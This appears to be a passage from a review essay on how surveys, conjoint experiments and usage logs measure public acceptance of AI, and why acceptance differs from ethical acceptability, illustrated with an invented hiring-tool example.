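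The researchers then have the same applicants choose between pairs of tools. Applicants are 20 percentage points more likely to choose a tool that is 90% accurate than one that is 80% accurate, and 5 points more likely to choose one that explains its decisions. An explanation is therefore worth about 2.5 points of accuracy to them, although the two ratings differed by only 0.4.

Weights inferred from choices also have problems, because they depend on the options offered. In the British conjoint experiment on visas, the tools' accuracy ranged from 80% to 99%. If it had ranged only from 85% to 90%, accuracy would have seemed half as important. A feature that all the options share gets no weight. Hardly anyone chooses a car for its brakes, because every car has them, but most people would rightly call brakes extremely important.

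*When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) examines a scheme in which people share personal data, in protected form, to help check automated hiring systems for bias. Participants chose between versions of the scheme with different rewards, safeguards and uses of the data, and they also ranked these features directly. The paper treats the ranking as a simple statement of importance and the choices as closer to a real decision.

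### The public, crowd workers and practitioners

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, compared three groups of Americans. The first was a sample of 743 people that matched the census on gender, age, race, region and income. The second was 755 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling data for AI. The third was 175 AI practitioners, most of whom answered an open call on Twitter. After excluding people who failed more than one attention check, the researchers analysed 516, 607 and 140 responses respectively.

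Participants first picked the five most important of 12 values for AI systems in general. If they had picked at random, 42% would have picked each value. In the census-matched sample, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowd workers mostly agreed, though fewer of them picked accountability. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often than the public, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

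Participants then rated how important seven of the values were for a particular system, such as one that a bank uses to reject loan applications. Jakesch and colleagues report baseline ratings for a white man judging the bank's system, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.83 for performance, 0.82 for both privacy and accountability, 0.81 for fairness, 0.80 for safety, 0.77 for transparency and 0.62 for autonomy. Nearly all the values are rated as important, and only autonomy, which the survey explained as giving people choices and control over their lives, is clearly lower.

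With background held constant, practitioners rated fairness about 0.06 lower than the public did, yet they were more likely to choose it as one of their five picks. They also rated privacy, safety, accountability and transparency lower, by 0.06 to 0.10, so their lower rating for fairness is weak evidence of where it ranks among their priorities. A company that looked only at the ratings might wrongly conclude that fairness is a lower priority for its engineers than for its customers.

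Finally, participants decided what developers should do when two values conflict. Most people in all three groups put safety before autonomy and transparency, and privacy before performance and fairness. The public split almost evenly between performance and fairness, while practitioners leaned towards fairness. That choice also depended on the setting, with people favouring performance for a clinic's diagnostic system and a film recommender, and fairness for the bank and for targeted advertising.

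These answers do not give a full ranking of the values, because the questions compared autonomy only with safety, not with fairness or performance. Participants also read that treating everyone equally "may make the system's predictions less accurate", but not by how much. Some may have imagined a loss of one percentage point and others a loss of twenty, which makes their answers hard to compare.

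Politics was one of the clearer influences. Liberals were 15.5% more likely than conservatives to put fairness before performance. Since 52% of the practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public, politics accounts for about 27% of the gap between the two groups on fairness. People who had experienced discrimination were more likely to put fairness before privacy, but not before performance. The setting and all the data on respondents together explained only 7% to 15% of the variance in the ratings and 3% to 8% in the choices between conflicting values, so most of the disagreement was between people with similar backgrounds.

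### What developers choose

Jakesch and colleagues ran their survey before chatbots were in general use, and few researchers seem to have repeated it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, also concludes that practitioners' priorities often differ from those of end users. It cites two studies for this, one of them evidently by Jakesch and colleagues.

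A newer survey reaches a rather different result for developers. In *AI Where It Matters* (2025), software developers picked five of eight principles for the AI tools they use in their own work:

| Principle | Picked by |
|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 85% |
| Privacy and security | 77% |
| Transparency | 72% |
| Goal maintenance (the AI sticks to the task) | 68% |
| Accountability | 67% |
| Steerability (the user can direct the AI) | 67% |
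| Fairness | 32% |
| Inclusiveness | 32% |

Everyone had to pick five principles, so the percentages add up to 500 and one principle can gain only at the expense of another. The 32% for fairness therefore doesn't show that two thirds of developers think it unimportant. One developer called all the principles important but chose as he or she did because "the basics aren't even done well". Developers were also answering as users of coding tools, which are seldom used to decide what anybody gets. Twice as many picked steerability as fairness, and steerability is close to a user's own control.

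The values people endorse can also be poor predictors of what they choose when values conflict. Tovmasyan, Weinstein and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Values tensions and values tradeoffs in the development of healthcare artificial intelligence*, asked 185 developers of healthcare AI how much they valued fairness, transparency and success at work (a proxy for profit). The developers then read scenarios from their industry. In one, a customer finds that an algorithm performs worse for a local minority group. The developer can warn other customers (transparency), pause the product and gather evidence (fairness), or market the product on its strengths (profit).

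Among the developers surveyed, endorsing a value correlated at 0.19 with intending to act on it. Workplace expectations correlated slightly more strongly, at about 0.25. When the developers had to name the single most beneficial course of action, their choice had almost no correlation (0.01) with the value they endorsed. The survey measured each value with one question, and the developers were young, with an average age of 27.6 and little more than two years in the job. The action they named as most beneficial may also not be the one they would take.

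Most of the 11 practitioners Roberts and Zarrin interviewed rarely reasoned from a list of values. They appealed instead to the law, company policy, the customer's business or technical safeguards. One software engineer said that nobody would blame a note-taking program if he used it to plan a robbery. When people like these rank fairness and autonomy in a survey, their rankings may have little to do with how they make decisions.

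### Equal weights on average

In *AI-Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) tried to avoid uniformly high ratings by having 1,099 German internet users judge whole versions of an AI system that detects tax fraud. Each respondent saw eight cards, each describing a different version. A green tick or a red cross showed whether the version met each of seven principles, and respondents rated it from 1 to 7. The table shows how much a tick raised the average rating, and each principle's share of the total.

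| Principle | Effect on rating | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability (the tax authority is liable for false accusations) | 0.80 | 19% |
| Fairness | 0.66 | 15% |
| Privacy | 0.66 | 15% |
| Security against hackers | 0.66 | 15% |
| Accuracy | 0.64 | 15% |
| Explanation | 0.57 | 13% |
| No human supervision | 0.32 | 7% |

Apart from the last principle, which concerns the machine's autonomy and not the taxpayer's, the weights are close to equal. Kieslich and colleagues conclude that a system should meet all the principles. But the near-equal averages conceal very different groups, which the researchers found by sorting respondents according to their individual weights:

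- 31% gave high and equal weight to everything.
- 24% hardly reacted to any of the principles.
- 15% cared mostly about privacy, security and accountability.
- 15% cared mostly about fairness, accuracy and accountability, and hardly about privacy or security.
- 14% reacted strongly only to the lack of human supervision, which they opposed.

People can care strongly about fairness without rejecting AI. Those who cared mostly about fairness were the most open to it, supporting its use in an average of 5.2 of 14 areas of life, compared with 3.7 for the indifferent group.

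The largest group's ratings don't fit a weighted sum. These respondents gave an average of 6.34 to the version that met all seven principles, but only between 1.91 and 2.28 to each of the seven versions that met some of them. Their overall average was 2.60. Since each principle had a tick on half of the cards, a weighted sum implies that a system meeting no principles would score as far below the average as the version meeting all seven scored above it. That would be 2.60 − 3.74 = −1.14, on a scale that starts at 1. These people apparently gave a system little credit for meeting some principles if it failed others, which is closer to a veto than to weighing. Or they may have just looked for a card without red crosses. The version that met all seven principles also had a green tick for "no human supervision", which not everyone would consider a merit.

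### Accuracy against explanations

The two methods can disagree, most clearly about accuracy and explanations. Some of the most accurate AI systems are too complex for anyone to explain, so developers sometimes have to choose between the two. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. It defines an interpretable system as one whose decisions people can explain in non-technical terms.

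Representative samples in the United States and the United Kingdom rated the importance of interpretability at 3.70 and 3.68 out of 5. Ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and also higher when the AI distributed something scarce. The system's accuracy made little difference, with ratings of at least 3.72 whether it was right 60% or 90% of the time.

Nussberger and colleagues then gave participants a slider that ran from a completely accurate AI that nobody could explain to a completely explainable AI that was not at all accurate. On average, people leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. Both results held in a representative sample of 1,344 Americans. The preference for accuracy was modest, at roughly a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and the effect of the stakes was tiny in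 the larger sample.

When stakes are high, people value explanations more but also give them up more readily for accuracy. These findings are compatible. Suppose explanations have an importance of 2.0 and accuracy 2.2 for a film recommender, while for a cancer test they have 4.0 and 4.8. Explanations matter twice as much for the cancer test, but the gap in favour of accuracy is 0.8 instead of 0.2, and a slider between the two measures only that gap.

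The slider's extremes probably also favoured accuracy, since an explanation from a system that is never right is useless. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of accuracy, which mentioned mistakes, may have favoured it too. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* used more realistic options and gave people more time. Two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days comparing three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability. They favoured accuracy in healthcare. In the other scenarios, they valued explanations at least as much, partly because explanations help individuals and society to learn and improve. Thirty-six jurors are too few to represent a country, but their votes suggest that the preference for accuracy depends on where AI is used.

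Not every trade-off between values depends on the setting. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) asked people about conflicts between values in automated decisions on insurance, jobs, mortgages and prison. Preferences differed significantly between the four settings only when fairness conflicted with either of two kinds of privacy: preventing someone from finding out whether a particular person's records were in the training data, and preventing someone from working out general facts about that data. When fairness conflicted with the second kind, preferences were similar for insurance and mortgages, and similar for jobs and prison, but differed between the two pairs.

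### Optimism about science in 24 countries

People's lasting principles may explain why they weigh the same features of AI differently. The largest recent study of this question is *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, October 2026). It uses provisional data from the eighth wave of the World Values Survey, an international survey on religion, family, politics, trust and many other topics. The data cover 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples, including Bolivia, Bangladesh, Sweden and the United States.

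The survey measured societal acceptance by asking whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of the respondents, 19,389 said good and 14,414 said bad, while 4,730 had never heard of AI and most of the rest did not know. After weighting, 57.4% of those who answered good or bad said good.

Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict people's opinion of AI from their other answers. Given one respondent who considered AI good and one who considered it bad, the model gave the first a higher score about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest predictor by far was whether respondents thought science and technology make the world better or worse. In separate models for each of the 24 countries, this question was among the ten best predictors at least some of the time in every country, and consistently so in 20. No other predictor was consistently among the top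 ten in more than five countries.

Removing the science question reduced the 77% only to about 75%, because many other answers contain some of the same information. The science and AI questions also both ask whether something very large and vague is good for everyone, so people who are optimistic about the world will tend to say yes to both. Flanders and Nungsari rightly argue that the two judgments are distinct because AI raises its own worries, such as surveillance and opaque decisions, but the same optimism could still influence both.

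The model also worked poorly in countries left out of its training data. Flanders and Nungsari trained it on 23 samples, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every country. The average success rate fell to 65%, and it was below 55% in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

### Eleven profiles, hardly any camps

Flanders and Nungsari also sorted the respondents into eleven profiles of people with similar values and social positions. They left the AI question out of the sorting because profiles built partly on opinions of AI would differ in those opinions by design. They then checked how many people in each profile considered AI good for humanity.

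| Profile, in brief | Share of respondents | Favourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Secular, liberal about private life, little trust in institutions | 9.3% | 62.2% |
| Traditional and very active in associations | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Religious mainstream | 12.7% | 60.6% |
| Religious, strict about morals, poorer, in favour of redistribution | 18.4% | 60.3% |
| Tolerant of some rule-breaking but in favour of harsh order | 5.1% | 59.0% |
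| Trusting of institutions and active in civic groups | 7.7% | 56.4% |
| Moderately secular and open | 8.8% | 55.2% |
| Very secular, liberal and open to outsiders | 9.9% | 54.1% |
| Disadvantaged, inactive in public life, wanting order | 8.3% | 53.1% |
| Closed to outsiders and attached to their locality | 4.9% | 51.1% |
| Religious and strict about family morals | 8.8% | 49.1% |

The most and least favourable profiles are only 13.1 percentage points apart, and they follow no clear order from religious to secular. Both religious and secular people appear at the top of the table and in its lower half. The differences between profiles account for 0.70% of the variance in opinion.

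Knowing respondents' value profiles barely helps predict whether they view AI favourably. Guessing "favourable" for everyone would be right 57.4% of the time. Taking profiles into account would change the guess only for the last profile in the table, where 50.9% are unfavourable, and would improve overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Two people with nearly the same values are almost as likely to disagree about AI as two people chosen at random.

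Other sorting methods placed many respondents in different profiles. When Flanders and Nungsari drew 1,000 people from each country and sorted them again, the range widened to 50.5–67.6%, but the profiles still accounted for only about 1% of the variance. The finding that profiles are only weakly linked to opinion is therefore more reliable than the figures for any one profile.

### How one value can push opinion both ways

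A personal value tells us what somebody cares about, but not whether she thinks AI helps or harms it. A simple way to write this is

- effect on opinion = importance of the value × how far AI seems to serve it

where the last term runs from −1 (AI destroys it) to +1 (AI fully serves it). Suppose two women both care a great deal, 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, about deciding by reason and not by inherited authority. One imagines an AI tutor that answers questions her family would not allow. For her, AI serves the value at +0.5, which raises her opinion of AI by 0.4. The other imagines an opaque system that replaces officials she could hold to account. For her the term is −0.5, and the same value lowers her opinion by 0.4. On average, the value seems to have no effect.

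Flanders and Nungsari found signs of this pattern for secular reasoning, meaning distance from religious authority and inherited moral obligations. Among moderately secular and open respondents, those who scored higher on it were more favourable to AI than others in their profile, but among people who trust institutions and belong to civic groups, those who scored higher were less favourable. They suggest that AI represents freedom from tradition to the first group and a loss of accountable human institutions to the second. They add that the groups may differ in their experience of AI or have different applications in mind.

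The positive effect held up after correction for the large number of tests, but the negative one did not, so the evidence for a reversal is only suggestive. The survey also didn't measure what people imagined AI would do, the most important part of the explanation. Flanders and Nungsari propose an experiment that describes the same technology to everyone but varies who runs it, who profits and whether humans oversee it. If the explanation is right, secular reasoning should raise approval in some versions and lower it in others.

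Optimism about science had a more consistent effect, clearly positive in nine of the eleven profiles, but its strength varied a lot. An increase of one standard deviation raised the chance of a favourable opinion by 4.7 percentage points among the traditional members of associations and by 16.6 points among very secular liberals. This variation was the only difference between profiles that persisted in every check.

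Values similar to fairness can also either raise or lower acceptance. Flanders and Nungsari note that people who care about equality may welcome AI if they expect it to widen access to services, or oppose it if they associate it with concentrated wealth and lost jobs. A developer who knows only that a group of users is egalitarian therefore cannot predict whether they will accept a system. Asking them how they expect the system to affect equality would help more.

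### National culture

Countries differ in how favourable people are to AI and in what predicts their opinion, and the two do not always vary together. Flanders and Nungsari divided the 24 samples into three groups by their values. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, which they call religious-traditional, 65.7% of those who took a side considered AI good, the highest share of the three groups. Yet optimism about science was lowest there and did not reliably predict people's opinions. In the ten secular countries, including Japan, Sweden and the United States, 61.0% were favourable, and people one standard deviation more optimistic about science were 14.3 percentage points more likely to be favourable. In the ten mixed countries, the figures were 57.3% and 8.0 points.

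The high figure for the religious-traditional countries, 65.7%, calls for some caution because it covers only people who knew enough to have an opinion. About 17% of respondents there had never heard of AI, compared with 6% in the secular countries, excluding people who gave no clear answer. The researchers also could not test whether the translated questions mean the same in every language.

A moderator is a factor that changes the strength of the link between two others. Suppose the link between usefulness and the intention to use an AI tool has a strength of 0.6 in one country and 0.3 in another. Country then moderates the effect of usefulness, but acceptance could still be higher in the second country, where almost everyone might want the tool whether they find it useful or not. Wang, Zhao and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis of AI adoption studies looks for such differences between national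 cultures. According to Flanders and Nungsari, it found that dimensions of national culture moderate the effects of several factors on people's attitudes to AI and their intention to adopt it. An acceptance model estimated in one country may therefore have the wrong weights for another.

A national culture score is an average, however, and most of the disagreement about AI in the World Values Survey is between people with similar values. The meta-analysis is about adoption, so its results may not apply to opinions about what AI does to humanity.

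Small comparisons of two countries are much weaker evidence. Lammert, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Culturally-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 100 researchers in China and 100 in Germany about their personal values and their acceptance of AI. The Chinese group scored higher on every part of acceptance, measured from 1 to 5:

| | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.3 | 3.8 |
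| Intention to use | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Ease of use | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Attitude towards using | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| "I use Artificial Intelligence without any worries" | 3.2 | 2.3 |

On a six-point scale, the Chinese group put more weight than the German group on power and achievement (3.8 against 3.2) and on tradition, conformity and security (4.0 against 3.5). The German group scored higher on concern for others and the wider world (4.6 against 4.3). Lammert and colleagues present this as typical of the Germans, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Both groups ranked self-direction, the wish to think and act independently, as their most important value.

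The article describes all the participants as AI researchers, but only four of the 200 came from computer science and none from engineering. Many were from the humanities, business, the social sciences or the physical sciences, and had confirmed that they worked with AI in some way. More than half of the German group had over ten years' experience in their field, compared with about a third of the Chinese group. The Chinese participants answered in Chinese and those in Germany in English, and the researchers did not test statistically whether the two versions measure the same thing.

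Lammert and colleagues compared the two countries' averages on values and on acceptance separately. They did not report whether the people who valued achievement or security more also accepted AI more. Two countries can differ in many ways, including regulation, the products available and how readily people choose high numbers on a questionnaire. The researchers could use their existing data to check whether values and acceptance are linked among the 100 people within each country.

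## What acceptance scores show about behaviour and about ethics

Lammert and colleagues found that the Chinese researchers they surveyed were keener to use AI than the German ones, but the survey did not record whether the Chinese researchers used it more, and it could not show whether using it was right. A company or government could easily take a high acceptance score to mean that people will use a system and that introducing it is ethically acceptable.

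### From intention to use

Acceptance models treat intention as the last step before behaviour, so they predict behaviour only as well as intention does. Researchers have mostly tested the link between the two by asking people how much they use a system. Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister (2007), in *Technology acceptance*, found that research on TAM had concentrated on intention and self-reported use, and asked whether this focus was justified.

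Wu and Du (2012) compared three measures of use (actual, reported and assessed) and found that intention correlated most closely with assessed use and least closely with actual use. The usual predictors also explained more of the variance in intention than in use. They conclude that intention is "not a good surrogate for usage".

A model can explain most of the variance in intention but little of the variance in use. The merged model that Naji and colleagues tested in Malaysia explained 74% of the variance in intention. Suppose that intention correlates at 0.60 with self-reported use and at 0.30 with logged use, and that the model's predictors affect use only through intention. The model then explains 0.60² × 74% = 27% of the variance in self-reported use, but only 0.30² × 74% = 7% of the variance in logged use. Both correlations are invented, but they show how a model that explains intention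 well can be nearly useless for planning how many licences to buy.

Tamilmani, Rana and Dwivedi, in *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology*, combined 60 studies based on UTAUT2, the consumer version of UTAUT, with more than 122,000 observations. They found a strong link between intention and use, the strongest path in the model. This need not contradict Wu and Du, because two answers from the same questionnaire share biases that a usage log does not.

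Jeyaraj (2021), in *Rethinking the Intention to Behavior Link in Information Technology Use*, analysed 113 studies. Intention predicted use in some but not in others, and differences in research design did not significantly account for this. Jeyaraj also found that studies confuse future use with current or past use. If a researcher asks someone in May whether she intends to use a chatbot and how often she used it in April, the answers cannot show that intention leads to use. The April use came first and probably shaped the intention.

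Intentions also change once people have tried something. Post, Veldstra and Ünal (2021), in *Acceptability and Acceptance of Connected Automated Vehicles*, distinguish attitudes before experience from attitudes and behaviour after it. Most of the research they review on self-driving cars covers only attitudes before experience. In one study that covered both stages, acceptance, trust and perceived usefulness rose after a session in a driving simulator and held steady after a drive on a test track, so a survey before the session would have underestimated how willing people became.

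### AI studies with usage logs

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers allowed a randomly chosen group of students to use AI. Permission raised the share of students using AI by 65.9 percentage points according to logs from the ChatGPT accounts students provided, and by 60.9 points according to students' own reports. Logs can miss a lot if people also use other products, as *Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025) notes about its own records, which covered one course tool but not ChatGPT. In the 2026 experiment, though, permission hardly changed the use of other AI models.

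On average, people can say fairly accurately whether they used AI, but they seem to be worse at saying what they used it for. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's accounts of their AI use with chat histories they then donated. An "oracle" use means asking a language model to settle a subjective personal question. When an oracle use was among a person's three most common uses in the logs, that person had ranked it in their bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. Letting the AI act as decision-maker came third in the self-reports and first in the logs.

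Errors in how the researchers sorted the chats probably don't explain this, because 92% of the participants who saw the analysis agreed that it accurately reflected their use. They may have forgotten what they asked, or found it embarrassing. Either way, questionnaires on how much people want to delegate may understate how much they already delegate.

Behaviour can also reveal reluctance. In *Opting out of generative AI*, Ulloa, Kulshrestha and Kacperski (2026) analysed an online experiment from September 2023 in which 1,636 Germans had to form an opinion on a renewable energy law. One group thought about it, another searched the web, and a third had to consult Perplexity, an AI search tool. The researchers counted people as avoiding the task if they left the survey on receiving the task or gave an unrelated answer.

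| Task | Avoided it |
|---|---|
| Think and write | 16.8% |
| Search the web | 30.9% |
| Use Perplexity | 51% |

Web search is the fairest comparison for measuring reluctance to use AI, because both tasks meant leaving the survey to look something up. The difference was about 20 points, some of which may reflect reluctance to try an unfamiliar product less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. Among people with less education, about 74% avoided the AI task.

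All participants answered the standard UTAUT2 questions before they learned their task. Education still predicted avoidance after the researchers accounted for those answers, so people with similar acceptance scores behaved differently depending on their education. A researcher who analysed only the people who finished the Perplexity task would have lost half of the group, including most of its less educated members, and would have overestimated AI's popularity.

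### Use without approval

Recorded use does not show that the user approves. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) asked students at a liberal arts college what had influenced their use of AI, and scored their answers with software that rates text as positive or negative. Between 83% and 92% of students with negative scores had used generative AI at some point, and between 69% and 85% had used it during the semester. Among students with positive scores, nearly 100% had used it at some point, and between 87% and 100% had used it during the semester.

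Students who liked AI used it more, but most of those who disliked it still used it. The software scores the words in an answer rather than the writer's opinion, so "I was afraid of failing the course" would probably count as negative even if the writer was grateful for the help. The logs study gives a small but more direct sign of use without approval, since 19 of its 52 participants wanted to reduce their use of AI as an oracle.

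A student who is free to stop using AI may think it is bad for her education and still use it, because her classmates do and she doesn't want to be the only one writing essays without it. Her use is evidence about her situation as much as about her opinion.

The gap widens when somebody else chooses the system. Scheer and Sonnberger (2026), in *Addressing "the ones behind"*, adapt a classification by the sociologist Ortwin Renn that sorts technologies by how people can respond to them:

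| | Household and leisure | Work | External, such as a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Buyers in a market | The company | Business, politics and civil society |
| How people show acceptance or rejection | Buying | Active use | Voting or protest |
| Way out | Easy | Difficult | None |

An AI language tutor belongs in the first column. The ranking tool belongs in the second column for the personnel officer whose employer requires it, and is close to the third for the applicants.

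Suppose that 100 officers must rank every application with the tool. Thirty like it, 50 put up with it and 20 think it is unjust, but the log shows that all 100 use it. Because use does not vary, neither intention, fairness nor any other variable can predict it. The officers' disagreement would show up elsewhere, perhaps in complaints to the works council or in how often they override the ranking. Yousafzai and colleagues asked in 2007 whether TAM holds equally when use is mandatory, and in a case like this there is no variation in use for it to explain.

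Non-use is also ambiguous because, as Scheer and Sonnberger point out, people who don't buy a product may lack interest, money or skill without objecting to it. They also argue that weak approval and weak disapproval usually lead to no action, so a quiet public may include many people who disapprove. Delegation and societal acceptance often involve no individual use to record, so a survey may be the best evidence available despite its faults.

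### The step from acceptance to ethical acceptability

*Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* (Taebi, 2016) defines social acceptance as a community accepting or merely tolerating a technology. Ethical acceptability involves reflecting on the moral issues the technology raises.

Public acceptance of an AI system does not imply that the system is ethically acceptable. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as "whatever most people accept is ethically acceptable". This premise is a moral claim, and a survey cannot establish it. If 90% of respondents agreed with it, their agreement would only be another fact about what people accept. David Hume made the general point in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), when he objected to writers who move without explanation from what is the case to what ought to be.

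Some moral theories do include such a premise. Taebi mentions forms of preferentialism, which treat people's actual preferences as necessary input for ethical decisions. But the verdict then depends on the theory as well as the preferences, and the theory would need rules for whose preferences count and whether misinformed ones do.

Taebi describes a real case in which people accepted a facility without knowing its risks. A company planning a uranium enrichment plant in Louisiana asked local communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they did. An enrichment plant is a chemical plant, but the company did not tell them about the radiological risks or give them a quantitative assessment of the dangers. It also consulted communities farther away instead of those closest to the proposed sites, who would have borne much of the risk.

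The second fault is that a majority can accept harm to a minority. If an AI system that looks for benefit fraud wrongly accuses one claimant in a hundred, the other 99 can sincerely approve of it. Some of the people who bear a risk can't answer a survey, such as people not yet born who will live near today's nuclear waste sites.

People can also accept something because somebody has manipulated or bought their consent. Compensation is a legitimate way to make up for a local burden, but Taebi cites a warning by Hannis and Rawles that it can become a bribe without ethical guidelines. An AI provider can win acceptance more cheaply, for example with a slider that gives users almost no real control.

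Resignation is harder to detect, because a resigned person may have all the facts. Taebi discusses proposals for several countries to share one nuclear waste repository. A poor country might willingly take a rich one's waste because it needs the money, and a rule based only on acceptance would regularly send waste from richer to poorer countries. Similarly, a job applicant who has seen every employer in town adopt the same ranking tool may tick "acceptable" because she has stopped expecting anything else.

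Better consultation helps with only some of these problems. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems* examines three projects that turned wastewater into drinking water and concludes that even an ideal participation strategy is not enough to ensure ethical acceptability.

### Accepted but discriminatory, fair but rejected

An invented case shows how little we may learn from a fairness score. In the earlier example of the town, each side has 500 applicants, of whom 200 northerners and 100 southerners are qualified. The tool selects 80% of qualified northerners, 60% of qualified southerners and 10% of unqualified applicants from each side for interview. Applicants see only their own results. Suppose they rate the tool's fairness 6 out of 7 if they get an interview and 5 if they don't, a gap close to the one in the experiment on Master status.

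| | Discriminatory tool | Tool with equal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified southerners selected | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Average fairness rating, northerners | 5.38 | 5.38 |
| Average fairness rating, southerners | 5.20 | 5.24 |
| Average fairness rating, everyone | 5.29 | 5.31 |

Because of the discrimination, 20 qualified people miss out on an interview, but the overall rating falls by only 0.02 points. Among southerners it falls by 0.04, which is less than the random error in an average of 500 ratings (about 0.07 if the standard deviation is 1.5). A survey of this size could not detect the drop, however well the researchers wrote the questions.

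Telling people the truth about the tool would help, but perhaps not enough. If a published audit lowered its fairness rating by 0.41 points, as unequal error rates did in the Master status experiment, the rating would fall to 4.88, still on the fair side of the midpoint.

Now suppose the employer fixes the tool so that it selects 80% of qualified people from both sides. Twenty more southerners get interviews and no northerner loses one. The employer announces that it has "adjusted the tool for applicants from the south", and many people take this as preferential treatment. If that perception lowered the tool's score by 1.99 points, as favouring disadvantaged groups did in the 2025 study of laypeople's attitudes, the score would fall from 5.31 to 3.32, and applicants would reject the fair version after accepting the discriminatory one.

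The rejection may come from a misunderstanding that a clearer announcement would have prevented. It may also rest on a good objection, for instance that the employer changed the criteria halfway through without telling anyone, or still offers no appeal. The average of 3.32 would be the same whichever reason people had.

### How acceptance and moral judgment can correct each other

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel, quoted by Taebi, warns of "the danger of equating acceptance with acceptability". He and Taebi both still take people's views into account, using a method called wide reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls introduced and Norman Daniels developed. Its users move back and forth between people's considered judgments about particular situations, general principles, and moral theories, revising whatever fits badly until all three agree as closely as possible. The approach is coherentist,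 meaning that a moral view gains support from how well it fits with the others rather than from one unshakeable foundation.

According to Taebi, van de Poel sees acceptance as a one-sided equilibrium that takes people's considered judgments as given and adjusts principles and theories to fit them. For van de Poel, ethical acceptability also requires scrutinising those judgments from a variety of moral theories and principles, so it is more comprehensive and includes acceptance. Taebi separates the two, placing acceptance at the level of judgments and acceptability at the level of theory, and thinks they should meet in the principles between them.

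Suppose an ethics committee approves the ranking tool without consulting any applicants. Van de Poel's view seems to imply that the committee has not fully assessed the tool's ethical acceptability. On Taebi's view, the committee has done the usual ethical analysis, but good governance requires more.

Either version can handle the ranking tool. Applicants judge the discriminatory tool fair, but most would also endorse the principle that equally qualified people should have equal chances, and the audit shows that the tool violates it. Their judgment has to be revised, since they formed it without knowing the rates. When they later object to the repaired tool, the principle supports the tool, but their objection may show that the list of principles was incomplete. If they resent that nobody announced the change, the employer could add a rule about giving notice.

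Taebi gives three reasons for including the opinions of people whom a technology affects. They have a moral right to be informed about risks that others impose on them and to consent to those risks. A democracy should respect a variety of moral views. And local people know things that experts don't, so even their fear or anger can point to a moral problem. These reasons do not give each person a veto. A patient can refuse an operation, but Taebi cites Sven Ove Hansson's point that letting every individual block an engineering project would be unrealistic. The applicants' rejection of the repaired tool is therefore a reason to re-examine it, but it does not justify bringing back the old one.

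The method requires considered judgments, meaning ones people have thought about. Taebi assumes that the people making them are able and willing to reflect and to take other people's convictions into account. A rating ticked between two other survey questions hardly meets this standard. The British citizens' juries that spent five days on accuracy and explanations came much closer.

A more serious worry is that a community could reach an equilibrium around a shared prejudice, with principles that support it. Taebi's proposal for nuclear waste offers some protection. Ideally, people would judge the rules without knowing whether the waste will end up near them. Since that is hardly possible, he suggests asking everyone to answer as if it will. For the ranking tool, employers could ask northerners which error rates they would accept if they lived in the south. This might make people too cautious,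 as Taebi admits of his own example, but a consensus reached that way would be fair to all participants.

Taebi says that the method can reveal why people disagree but cannot settle moral dilemmas, and he doesn't promise that it will produce a consensus. He illustrates it with a hypothetical example and says that researchers still need to test whether it can bridge the gap between acceptance and acceptability.

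### Accepting or rejecting the people responsible

Scheer and Sonnberger argue that people who accept or reject a technology are mainly responding to the decisions of those responsible for it. On their view, it is a mistake to treat the system itself as the object of these judgments, as the discussion so far has done. They start from the idea that acceptance is an act of communication. People who protest against a coal plant are addressing the people and institutions that develop, own, license or regulate it, and the technology stands in for them.

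Their examples come from energy. Residents often support wind power in general but oppose a particular wind farm because they distrust the developer or consider the planning unfair. A solar park may seem legitimate if a local cooperative owns it but meet resistance if an outside firm does. Few people have any experience of hydrogen technology, so they judge it by their trust in companies and regulators. AI resembles hydrogen in this respect, since hardly anyone can inspect a model. This may be why trust in institutions predicted trust in AI so well in the survey by Choung and colleagues.

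The argument about communication does not, however, establish that people respond primarily to those responsible for a system. A passenger who complains to an airline about a broken seat is addressing the airline, but her complaint is about the seat. The system itself also seems to matter a great deal, since accuracy strongly influenced people's choices in the British conjoint experiment even though nothing about the government changed. Scheer and Sonnberger's paper is conceptual and contains no data of its own, so the claim remains untested.

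Scheer and Sonnberger's claim is easy to test, and they suggest what to measure: whom people hold responsible, how much they trust each of those actors, whether they think the actors serve the public or themselves, and how the actors respond to criticism over time. Researchers could add the operator to a conjoint experiment, so that the same ranking tool, with the same accuracy and right of appeal, comes from a public job centre, a large technology company or the employer itself. If the operator changed people's choices more than accuracy did, Scheer and Sonnberger would be right about ranking tools.

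How the employer should respond depends on why applicants reject the repaired tool. If they misread the announcement, the employer should explain it better. But if they reject the tool because this employer ran a discriminatory one for years without noticing, their distrust is reasonable, and another explanation from the employer won't remove it. They might accept the same tool if an independent body checked its results and could order the employer to change it.
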